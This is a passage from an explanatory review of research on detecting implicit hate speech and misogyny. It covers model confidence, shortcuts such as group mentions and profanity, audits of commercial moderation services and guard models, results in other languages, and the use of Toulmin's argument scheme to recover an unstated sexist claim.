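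A website may want to know how sure the model is, so that it can send doubtful posts to a person. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the model's confidence. The first was to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The second was to run the same post several times with varied prompts and count how often the answers agreed. If the model answers yes in four runs out of five, for example, the agreement score for yes is 0.8. The third was to read the probability the model assigned to the answer word.

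Stated confidence mostly fell between 70% and 80%, and agreement was usually above 90%, whether the posts were easy or hard. Stated confidence therefore looked well calibrated on *Latent Hatred*, where the models were right about that often, and poorly calibrated on ToxiGen, where they were nearly always right. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 5 points on *Latent Hatred* to 14 on ToxiGen, while the gap for agreement shrank from 17 points to about 4.

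The prompt may also have caused some of this. Its six worked examples had confidences of 60%, 70%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 90%, an average of 73%, and the models may have copied the pattern.

A website can use a model's confidence to choose which posts a person should check if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Of the confidence measures, the probability of the answer word best separated wrong answers from right ones. On ToxiGen, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower probability than a randomly chosen right one about nine times in ten. On *Latent Hatred*, which has the posts where a website would most need this information, the same was true only about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

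### Mistaking the mention of a group for hate

Zhang and colleagues compared datasets and traced the false alarms to words like those in the headline, which names a group, "black women", next to "vandals" and "target". Llama 2 and Mixtral raised many false alarms on *Latent Hatred* and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where harmless posts often mention groups in connection with crime or politics. They raised far fewer on ToxiGen, and GPT-3.5 raised none there with any prompt. ToxiGen's harmless statements are bland, such as one about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century. That statement also names a group, so a group's name alone can't be enough to cause a false alarm. False alarms seem to occur when the name appears beside a violent or contentious topic.

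Datasets differ in many ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Some of the false alarms may also be hateful posts that were mislabeled as harmless. The tweets labeled harmless in *Latent Hatred* came from the accounts of hate groups, and many of the labels were decided by a two-to-one vote. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) looked at posts labeled harmless that their classifier had confidently called hateful, and thought some were obviously hateful. Labeling errors could inflate a false alarm rate of 30%, but they could hardly account for a rate of 99%.

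Cheremetiev and colleagues also ran a small identity-swap test. Their classifier gave a 0.69 probability of hate to a sentence calling Jews stupid, 0.68 when the sentence named Muslims, 0.65 for Black people, 0.55 for gay people, 0.53 for white people, and 0.41 when it said only "they". The score should drop somewhat for "they", because the sentence no longer names a protected group, but the other differences are harder to justify. A website that removed posts scoring above 0.6 would delete the insult to Muslims and keep the same insult to gay people. Their published examples don't include women. The classifier was trained on labelled posts, so the problem isn't limited to prompting.

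The shortcut most harms people who talk about their own group or report what others did to it. Zhang and colleagues say it would also be unfair for a platform to filter out all discussion of Black people. A filter that used the same shortcut would remove news about attacks on women along with posts that attack them.

### Mistaking swearing for hate

Swearing is the other common shortcut. To test it, Ye and colleagues sorted HateCheck's English sentences into four groups, hateful or harmless, with or without profanity. They then replaced swear words with a blank or a tag showing only that a swear word had been there, or added a swear word to the end of a clean sentence. They gave the sentences to four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 in 8B and 14B versions, and Gemma 3 12B), to Perspective API and to Llama Guard 3, a model built for moderation.

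The clearest evidence comes from the harmless sentences. Blanking out the profanity in those that contained it, such as a complaint about a late train, raised accuracy sharply, often to nearly 100%. Adding a swear word to harmless sentences that had none greatly lowered accuracy across the models, even though the added words were general, were aimed at nobody, and gave no reason to classify the sentences as hateful.

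The results for hateful sentences are harder to interpret. When Ye and colleagues blanked out the profanity, accuracy fell for every system, and Perspective API's fell the most. But in some sentences the offensive word makes the sentence hateful, and what remains without it may be harmless, so a model would be right to change its classification. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the drop partly reflects how HateCheck combines profanity with hate. Accuracy fell much less when they used the tag instead of a blank, so the models were apparently responding more to the presence of profanity than to any particular word. Adding profanity to clean but hateful sentences made little difference to the language models.

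Adding a swear word to a harmless sentence reduced the accuracy of larger models more than that of smaller ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on such cues. But the four general models they tested range only from 8 to 14 billion parameters and come from three developers, so differences in training could explain the pattern just as well. Llama Guard 3 performed best with added swearing, which suggests that training a model for the task can reduce its reliance on swear words.

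Slurs make the problem harder because most uses of them express contempt. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that praise a group but call it by a slur. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Treating every slur as harmful is a defensible policy for strangers' posts, but it wrongly flags reclaimed slurs.

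### Newer models and the identity of the speaker

A prompt can state who wrote a post, but early models made poor use of this information. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested three language models on posts containing slurs for gender-queer people. None got an F1 above 0.39 on posts by gender-queer authors, even when the prompt said that the author was gender-queer. Adding worked examples that explained how gender-queer people use these words improved the results.

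Later models do better. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, gave models a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts, and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. The posts varied independently in the slur used, the user's demographics and other features. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects the decision. Multimodal models accept images as well as text. Davidson's published code, *multimodal-llms-for-content-moderation-replication*, turns the posts into images, some with faces, and runs them through GPT-4o, Gemini and several open models.

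The larger, more advanced models used context and came close to the human judgements. An earlier version of the study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o's decisions about whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke the policy depended on the author's race, much as people's did. Bias towards particular words and demographic groups was pervasive, but smaller models showed more of it. Some models also responded strongly to visual signs of identity.

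Close agreement with people is good evidence that a model has learned the social rules about slurs, but not that it applies a given policy. Davidson found that prompts could strengthen a model's sensitivity to context but could not remove it, so a website could not get a model to apply the same rule to every author through prompting alone. On most websites, an author's race or gender can only be guessed from a name and a photograph, which may be misleading or fake.

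Giving the model itself a demographic identity is less promising. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that telling models to answer as a person from a particular group made them less confident but brought them no closer to human judgements, which fits the results of Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues on sexist tweets. Jradi and colleagues got better results by having the model judge separate attributes of a post. A regression then combined these judgements into a single hate score, giving more weight to the confident ones. This score explained up to 71% of the variation in human-based scores and did better than asking the model for a score directly. It also lets a moderator see which attribute produced a high score.

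Current models also reason at length before answering. *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) found that three leading models reasoned more about decisions that took people longer. Both people and models put in more effort when the posts did not differ in the features that usually decide the outcome. If this holds for real posts, a website could send the posts that needed the most reasoning to human moderators, which might work better than asking the model for a percentage.

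The false alarm rates for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current model is wrong. But newer models can still disagree with a dataset's labels. On EDOS, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt did much worse than systems trained on the dataset's labels, probably in part because the prompt didn't convey the dataset's conventions about what counts as sexist.

### Adding background knowledge

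Many implicitly hateful posts make sense only to readers who know about some event, person or code. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short background note for each post, without telling it that the purpose was to detect hate. They trained a small classifier on the posts and notes together. Adding the notes raised the classifier's macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.75 on *Latent Hatred* and from 0.79 to 0.85 on MAMI, a set of memes labelled for misogyny.

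They also asked Gemini to classify the posts directly. It scored 0.70 on the tweets, slightly below the classifier without notes, and 0.86 on the memes, slightly above the classifier with notes. For memes, a website with access to Gemini could therefore skip both the notes and the classifier. The classifier with notes was better at sorting tweets into types of implicit hate, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.26 for Gemini alone. Most of that advantage came from training, since the classifier scored 0.51 without notes.

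Notes can also mislead the classifier. They averaged 78 tokens (words or parts of words), while the tweets averaged only 17, so a note can outweigh the post. The classifier did best when it received the post and the note as separate inputs. When Gemini rewrote the post to include the background, macro-F1 fell to 0.71, below the score with no notes. Even the best version missed 158 hateful tweets and flagged 187 harmless ones that the classifier had judged correctly without notes. One of the harmless tweets warned readers that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, would ruin their lives. The note described the movement's ideology, and the classifier flagged the tweet. This is the group-mention problem again, but here the sensitive words came from the note.

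The gain also depends on the classifier. When Cheremetiev and colleagues gave a different small model notes from an uncensored version of Llama 2, its macro-F1 on *Latent Hatred* rose only from 77.1 to 77.3 out of 100.

### Naming the coding device

Another approach is to explain in the prompt how people disguise hate. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) list six devices: irony, metaphor, puns, abbreviations, idioms and argot (a community's private vocabulary). They added the names, definitions or examples of these devices, in various combinations, to prompts for Baichuan 2 and two sizes of a Chinese version of Llama 2. On *Latent Hatred*, the best combination raised the larger Llama model's F1 for hateful posts from 0.33 to 0.43. On a Chinese dataset, ToxiCN, every combination made both Llama models perform worse.

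These scores are poor with or without the devices. About 35% of the posts in their version of *Latent Hatred* are hateful, so flagging every post would give an F1 of about 0.52, higher than any of the prompts achieved.

Wei and colleagues got much better results than prompting by training a simple classifier on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a post. For the smaller Llama model, this gave an F1 of 0.63 on *Latent Hatred* without any mention of devices and 0.70 with their definitions. Training the classifier brought most of the improvement over prompting. The definitions added a useful 7 points, though this gain is somewhat overstated because it comes from the best of 21 combinations. More information didn't always help, since models given names, examples and definitions together were more likely to flag neutral posts about sensitive groups.

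A list of devices also doesn't give a model the meaning of a particular coded word. *Explain the Flag* addresses this by pairing language models with curated vocabularies of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek, and it explains to users why it flagged a post. A vocabulary can resolve a coded word as soon as someone adds it, but by then the people using the word may have switched to another.

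### Training on embeddings and sorting posts by difficulty

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Cheremetiev and colleagues took general embedding models, trained them further on hate speech datasets and added a small classifier on top. Their system reached a macro-F1 of 81.7 when trained and tested on *Latent Hatred*, 1.1 points above the best earlier system. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, their best result was 1.8 points below the best earlier result.

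The large gain came on unfamiliar data, where a classifier trained on *Latent Hatred* and tested on ToxiGen scored 84.8, against 64.5 for the best earlier system. This matters more than the small differences on a single dataset, because a website's posts never look exactly like the training set. The earlier systems used much smaller models, so size may explain some of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B, a text-generating model slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter embedding model behind the 84.8, scored only 71.4 after training on the same data. The trained classifier is less flexible than a prompted one, because a website that changes its definition of hate has to relabel posts and train again instead of rewriting the prompt.

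Prompting a large model for every post is slow and expensive, so *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) first uses a small model to decide what each post requires. If the meaning is explicit, a small classifier labels the post. If the post alludes to a hidden target, GPT-4 writes an explanation that a small classifier uses to label the post. If the meaning depends on missing context, as in a remark about how "brave" a woman is to wear something, GPT-4 infers the context and labels the post itself, following written rules that other prompts have refined on training examples.

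This system classified 82.3% of posts correctly on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, compared with 75.4% for GPT-4 prompted with five examples. On *Latent Hatred*, it classified 69.6% correctly, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4. Its accuracy was also about 3 points higher on each dataset than that of DuPL, a system in which language models generate opposing arguments about the possibly hateful parts of a post, though DuPL had the higher F1 on *Latent Hatred*. The new system used about 0.7 calls to a large model per post, compared with about 2.5 for DuPL.

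Sorting the posts saves money but lowers accuracy on the easy ones. When Wang and colleagues sent the easy posts through the GPT-4 procedure as well, accuracy on them rose from 81.6% to 88.8% on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and from 63.7% to 71.0% on *Latent Hatred*. A website that could afford it would get more accurate results by treating every English post as hard. The system's gains also depend heavily on which large model it uses. With Gemini 2.5 in place of GPT-4, the whole system scored 72.9% and 61.5% on the two datasets, lower than GPT-4 with a simple prompt.

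The classifier for hidden targets also gains an advantage by training partly on the test posts themselves, using labels it has guessed. A website could do this with a day's backlog but not with a post that needs an immediate decision. The system also misclassifies some posts that it sends to the correct branch. In a Chinese example, someone remarks that a woman who rose quickly at work must be good at communicating with male bosses. The system sent the post to the branch for hidden targets but still classified it as harmless, which Wang and colleagues attribute to positive workplace words such as "promoted".

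## Moderation services and guard models

A website that doesn't want to write prompts or train its own classifier can use a moderation service. The website sends a post and gets back a score for each category of harm, such as 0.71 for hate and 0.35 for harassment. The website's staff choose a threshold and decide what happens to posts that score above it. Hartmann and colleagues describe three common arrangements. Human moderators can make every decision with the score as a guide, they can check only the posts that score close to the threshold, or the software can automatically delete every post above the threshold. Automatic deletion is the cheapest, but Jigsaw advised users of Perspective API against it.

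The models behind these services are usually classifiers trained on labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trains such classifiers on thousands of texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. If few of the examples contain implied hostility, the classifier may miss it even though the policy covers it.

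### An audit of five services

Customers can't inspect the models behind moderation services, so Hartmann and colleagues tested five services from the outside: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries, using texts from four datasets. The hate speech is mainly explicit in Civil Comments (48 words per comment on average) and HateXplain (short posts), and mainly implicit in ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). The table shows the share of hateful posts that each service missed and the share of harmless posts that it flagged.

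| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% | – |
| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |

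The table leaves out OpenAI's error rates on ToxiGen because they don't match the published accuracy. On balanced data, those error rates would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the published figure is 70.3%. The HateXplain figures also suggest that about 59% of that set was hateful, although the audit describes all four sets as balanced. Such an imbalance would affect accuracy but not the two error rates.

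Every service missed a far larger share of the hate in the implicit sets than in Civil Comments. Amazon missed 8.1% of the hateful posts in Civil Comments and 51.9% in ToxiGen, while Perspective missed 20.9% and 75.4%. Disputed labels can't explain much of this gap, because for these two sets Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which all annotators agreed. The sets also differ in that Civil Comments has longer texts, which give a classifier more context, and GPT-3 wrote ToxiGen's statements. But people wrote the posts in SBIC, and all five services still missed a larger share of the hate there than in Civil Comments. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, which may have helped its Perspective API on that set, although Amazon did even better.

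The main problem on HateXplain was false alarms. The services flagged between 41% and 77% of harmless posts. Google's low miss rates on the two explicit sets are less impressive because it also flagged more than half of the harmless posts in both. Its AUC on HateXplain was 52.2%, barely better than guessing.

These figures are no longer a good guide to which service to use. OpenAI has moved its service to a newer model, omni-moderation, which also accepts images. Perspective API is about to close, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to a replacement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may also have changed their models since 2024, but this is hard for customers to check because the companies disclose little about their model versions.

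### Choosing a threshold

Perspective had an AUC of 82.9% on ToxiGen, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about five times in six. But its accuracy was only 61.6%, compared with the 50% it would have achieved by flagging nothing.

A badly placed threshold can make a classifier inaccurate even when its AUC is high. Suppose three hateful posts score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three harmless ones score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The AUC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags nothing and gets half the posts wrong. A threshold of 0.3 would classify all six correctly. Perspective's error rates are consistent with a threshold that is too high, since it flagged almost no harmless statements but missed three quarters of the hateful ones.

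A rough calculation shows how much a better threshold could help. If the scores of hateful and harmless statements followed two bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy on a balanced set would be

best accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For Perspective this gives about 75%, well above the 61.6% it achieved. For Amazon, whose AUC on ToxiGen was 79.2%, it gives about 72%, hardly more than its actual 70.4%. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the two services had different problems. A lower threshold would have fixed much of Perspective's. Amazon's threshold was already about right for a balanced set, and its model simply gave many hateful and harmless statements similar scores.

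The best threshold also depends on how common hate is. Suppose a website gets 10,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and Amazon's service makes errors at the same rates as on ToxiGen. It would catch about 48 of the hateful posts. It would also flag 7.2% of the 9,900 harmless posts, or about 713, so 6% of its flags would be correct. With Perspective's error rates, the website would catch about 25 hateful posts and flag 119 harmless ones, and 17% of the flags would be correct.

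A website that deletes posts automatically might reasonably prefer Perspective's results, despite its lower accuracy in the audit. A website with enough moderators to read 761 flagged posts might accept Amazon's results to catch twice as much hate. False alarms would probably be rarer on a general website, because ToxiGen's harmless statements all concern minority groups and most ordinary posts don't.

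Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the services gave customers little help with this choice. Perspective's documentation explained how to interpret a score of 0.7 as opposed to 0.9. Google warned customers in its documentation that "you should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", even though its product consists of scores.

### Scores for women and other groups

The audit also compared the services' performance on eight groups, using a measure called pinned AUC. For each group, half of the test posts are about that group, and the other half are a random sample of the whole dataset. The table shows the results for ToxiGen, in per cent.

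| Service | Women | Asian | Black | Disabled | Jewish | Latino | LGBTQIA+ | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86 | 80 | 68 | 80 | 77 | 71 | 69 | 75 |
| Google | 76 | 75 | 66 | 41 | 49 | 73 | 57 | 50 |
| Microsoft | 71 | 65 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| OpenAI | 82 | 86 | 87 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Perspective | 90 | 85 | 75 | 82 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 86 |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that posts about women consistently received the most accurate moderation. On ToxiGen, four services did best on posts about women, but OpenAI's did worst on them. Only Microsoft's service did best on women on Civil Comments, and none did on HateXplain. The services still did fairly well on posts about women overall, with Amazon scoring 95 and Perspective 94 on Civil Comments. But each group has its own set of posts, and those about women may have been easier to moderate. This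 is one reason these results can differ from those of tests that use the same sentence for every group and change only the group named.

A good AUC for women doesn't mean that a service catches most misogyny, because its threshold for flagging may be set too high. Over-flagging was extreme for some groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

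### Which words change the score

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups with an identity-swap test. They made 34 pairs of neutral words, each matching a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group, and swapped the words in otherwise identical sentences. This gave 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the sentence about the marginalised group from the score of the sentence about the dominant group, so a negative result meant that the sentence scored as more hateful when it named the marginalised group.

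"Gay" had the largest reported effect, with an average difference of −0.24. A shift of that size would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, enough for deletion at a threshold of 0.5. Terms for women and for Black people raised scores only a little, and terms for Latino people often lowered them. OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall. The audit provides little evidence about disability because its templates didn't mention it.

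The small effect for women means that naming women seldom causes a false alarm. It doesn't show whether the services detect contempt for women, since the swapped words were neutral and the largest differences appeared in harmless sentences. In hateful sentences, the rest of the text often pushes the score close to its maximum, so the name of the group can't add much.

The third experiment used SHAP to measure how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. SHAP hides words in different combinations and averages the change in score that each word causes. Suppose a service scores "gay neighbours" at 0.6, "gay" alone at 0.5, "neighbours" alone at 0.1, and an empty text at 0.1. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.4 when the text is empty and by 0.5 when "neighbours" is already there, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. The contribution of "neighbours" is 0.05. The two contributions add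 up to 0.5, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

For harmless texts that the services flagged, the words that contributed most to the scores included "gay", "jews" and "muslim". With Google's service, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. For hateful texts that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had lowered the scores. This could be especially a problem for benevolent sexism, which is full of pleasant words, although the audit didn't test it separately. "Feminine" and "girls" were among the five words that most lowered Google's scores on the HateXplain posts it missed. However, Google missed only 4% of the hateful posts in that set, so this finding is based on few examples.

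Hartmann and colleagues ran this analysis only on texts that the services got wrong, so it shows that identity terms contribute to errors but not how often they led to correct answers. A service that ignored identity terms would have trouble telling an attack on an identity group from an attack on a football team.

The researchers also read 928 of the false alarms and 1,086 of the missed texts. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses, and texts that referred to the target indirectly made up another 8% to 15%. In 7% to 12% of the misses, the researchers thought the text wasn't hateful and the dataset had mislabeled it. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the false alarms. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but only 6% of Perspective's.

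### Seven systems and the same sentences

Services can also disagree about overt hate. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Two were moderation services (OpenAI's omni-moderation and Mistral's), four were general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the last was Perspective API. Most of the sentences said that "all" or "some" members of a group had some repellent quality, and many added a call to exclude or harm them. The 125 groups ranged from races and religions to animal rights activists.

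Mistral's service gave these hostile sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave them only 0.514. Hostile sentences about Christians averaged 0.970 from Mistral's service and 0.588 from Perspective, and those about "woke people" averaged 0.943 from Mistral's service and 0.417 from OpenAI's. Across all seven systems, average scores were higher for hostility based on sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769) than for hostility based on class (0.576) or education (0.557). This is roughly the pattern to expect from a system whose policy protects the first three categories but not the other two.

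Different scores don't always lead to different decisions, because the systems use different cut-offs. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services both return a yes-or-no verdict with each score, and Fasching and Lelkes inferred the cut-offs by comparing the scores with the verdicts. OpenAI's service appeared to flag sentences at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629, so a score of 0.5 would count as hate on OpenAI's service but not on Mistral's. A website that switched provider and kept its old threshold could change its moderation policy without noticing.

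The general models had no fixed cut-off. The score at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched from "not hate" to "hate" varied with the group, and for the worst slurs it was close to zero, so nearly any sentence containing them counted as hate. Both moderation services applied the same cut-off to every group, but Fasching and Lelkes point out that this doesn't make them fair, because any bias may already be in the scores.

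They also treat a wide spread of scores within one system as a sign of inconsistency, which is harder to accept. The sentences range from insults to demands for violence, so a system that distinguishes between them ought to produce a spread. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's service covered a range of only 0.014, compared with 0.747 for OpenAI's. Mistral's range was narrow mostly because its service gave almost every sentence a very high score.

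A smaller set of sentences praised the same groups. Those without slurs averaged below 0.02 on most systems but about 0.1 on Mistral's service and Perspective. Part of the difference comes from praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, which Mistral's service scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's at 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives. A moderator might well disagree, since praising the Klan fairly clearly promotes hatred. Claude scored praise that used a slur for Black people between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored it between 0.018 and 0.142.

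### How guard models differ

A guard model screens users' messages to a chat model, the chat model's replies, or both. The choice matters for detecting implied hostility because some replies are hateful only in context. If a user asks why women can't manage money, a reply that lists bland-sounding reasons implies that the insult in the question is true, and a system that screens only the reply may miss this.

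Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compare how several guard models work. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks a text against 14 categories of hazard and returns "safe" or "unsafe", with the category for unsafe text. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the text and returns the probability that the text violates it, so someone still has to choose a threshold. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. It doesn't name a category, so a website can't tell whether WildGuard flagged a message for hate or something else.

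A guard model can still rely on particular words even when it is given a written policy. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of three guard models matched those of a simple blocklist more often than chance would explain. This raises a question about what the models learned in training.

### Guard models on implicit hate

The newest guard models do well on HateCheck's implicit sentences in English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, a list of offensive words, and an older type of toxicity classifier. They measured how often each system missed implicitly hateful sentences and how often it flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counter-speech and negated insults.

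| System | Implicit hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.7% | 52.7% | – |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0% | 41.3% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.7% | 60.7% | 0.87 |

PolyGuard missed only one of the 140 implicit sentences, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. The larger Qwen3Guard balanced the two kinds of error better, although it still flagged about a quarter of the harmless sentences. It can also label a text "controversial", and a website that treated this label as a flag would wrongly flag most of the harmless look-alikes. Individual annotators who labelled the same English sentences reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences they got right) of 0.99,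 which is a very high standard partly because HateCheck leaves out disputed cases.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston all disclose ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools rely too much on wording. However, they published the results for every sentence. Some of HateCheck's limits, such as its age and blunter sentences, favour the guard models. Another puts them at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them to judge requests to a chat model, not social media posts.

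Results on real posts are weaker. *HatePrototypes* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 52.1 out of 100 for a small version of Llama Guard on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and 49.5 for another guard model, BLOOMz-Guard, on a dataset of implicit hate. When a simple classifier instead compared each post's internal representation in the model with those of typical hateful and harmless posts, Llama Guard's score rose to 70.3 and BLOOMz-Guard's to 60.9. The internal representations apparently contained information about implicit hate that the models' normal verdicts didn't use. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), which included Llama Guard 3, also concluded that guard models aren't good enough to detect bias against social groups without further work.

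Some of the clearest examples concern women. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki et al., 2025) includes a tweet whose author saw a woman park well and called it "a first for me". Llama Guard and ShieldGemma rated it safe, while OpenAI's service flagged it. Only ShieldGemma flagged another tweet, which says that female football commentators can't be trusted. Neither tweet contains an insult, and the first is a compliment on the surface.

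The overall scores from that study are harder to use. Machlovi and colleagues combined ten datasets, on which OpenAI's service got a macro-F1 of 0.77, Llama Guard 0.74 and ShieldGemma 0.61. But some of the texts labelled "unsafe" are strange choices, such as a remark about eating yellow snow as a child and a report that police had fired tear gas at a protest. A system that sensibly called these safe was counted as wrong. ShieldGemma also scored lower because the team gave it several policies in one prompt, and its probabilities then seldom reached the threshold for a violation.

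The same team trained its own model, SafePhi, on the combined data. It scored 0.89 on held-out texts from the same ten datasets but only 0.53 on a separate set of hateful and harmless tweets, where Llama Guard scored 0.66. Much of SafePhi's advantage seems to have come from learning patterns specific to those ten datasets.

### Other languages

English results can be misleading for a website whose users write in other languages. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues in eleven languages, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 63.4% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters, compared with between 9% and 24% in the other nine. PolyGuard missed 15.9% in Arabic and 40.0% in Hindi, although its training covered both languages.

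A larger model didn't solve this. Across the nine better-served languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. The AUC for Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and for Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Individual native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on the Arabic sentences, so the sentences weren't unusually obscure.

The Hindi results also show why false alarms alone are a poor measure of fairness. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they missed much of the hate aimed at Hindi speakers.

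### Changing the written policy

If a guard model takes its policy as input with each post, a website can try to fix a recurring mistake by editing the policy. Chance and Chang tested this with reclaimed slurs. Each of their 300 posts contained one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women. Members of those communities had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many, and assigned them to much the same categories as the derogatory ones.

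Adding a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average probability of a violation that ShieldGemma assigned fell for derogatory uses as well as reclaimed ones, by 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. That may be slightly harsh, as the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, but they are right that the edit makes ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

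Most of the systems tested did best on the slur for women, but OpenAI's service gave many derogatory uses of that slur a hate score near zero and a low harassment score. The sample is small, at 100 posts per slur, but the result is worrying for gendered abuse because a website that lowered its harassment threshold still wouldn't catch those posts.

Training a model specifically to follow written policies may work better than editing the policy of an existing guard model. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model trained this way, which got an F1 of 91% on its developers' own hate speech test, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. On an outside dataset both scored 84%, though the CoPE model is much smaller and costs far less to run.

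OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the same approach with a reasoning model. It reads a policy and a text, then writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a moderator can see how it applied the policy. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. To save time and computing power, the company runs a small classifier first for some kinds of harm and uses a reasoning model only on the texts that the classifier flags. If a website did this for hate speech, the first classifier would need a very low threshold, because any implied insult it missed would never reach the reasoning model, which is more likely to detect it.

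## Recovering the unstated claim in misogynistic text

A reasoning model can catch an implied insult only if it works out what the writer left unsaid. "I can't stand women talking about football" contains no slur or threat, and its words are all common in harmless posts. Its hostility depends on an unstated belief about women that the reader has to supply. A word-based detector can't supply that belief, and it would find almost the same words in "I can't stand people who mock women talking about football", which takes the women's side.

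### Claim, ground and warrant

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a scheme for analysing arguments that helps to write the missing belief down. The claim is the conclusion that a speaker wants others to accept. The ground is the fact that the speaker offers in support, and the warrant is the general rule that makes this fact count as support. Speakers often leave out the warrant because they expect listeners to share it. The football sentence breaks down like this:

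- Ground: the person talking about football is a woman.
- Claim: she should not be talking about football.
- Warrant: football is for men.

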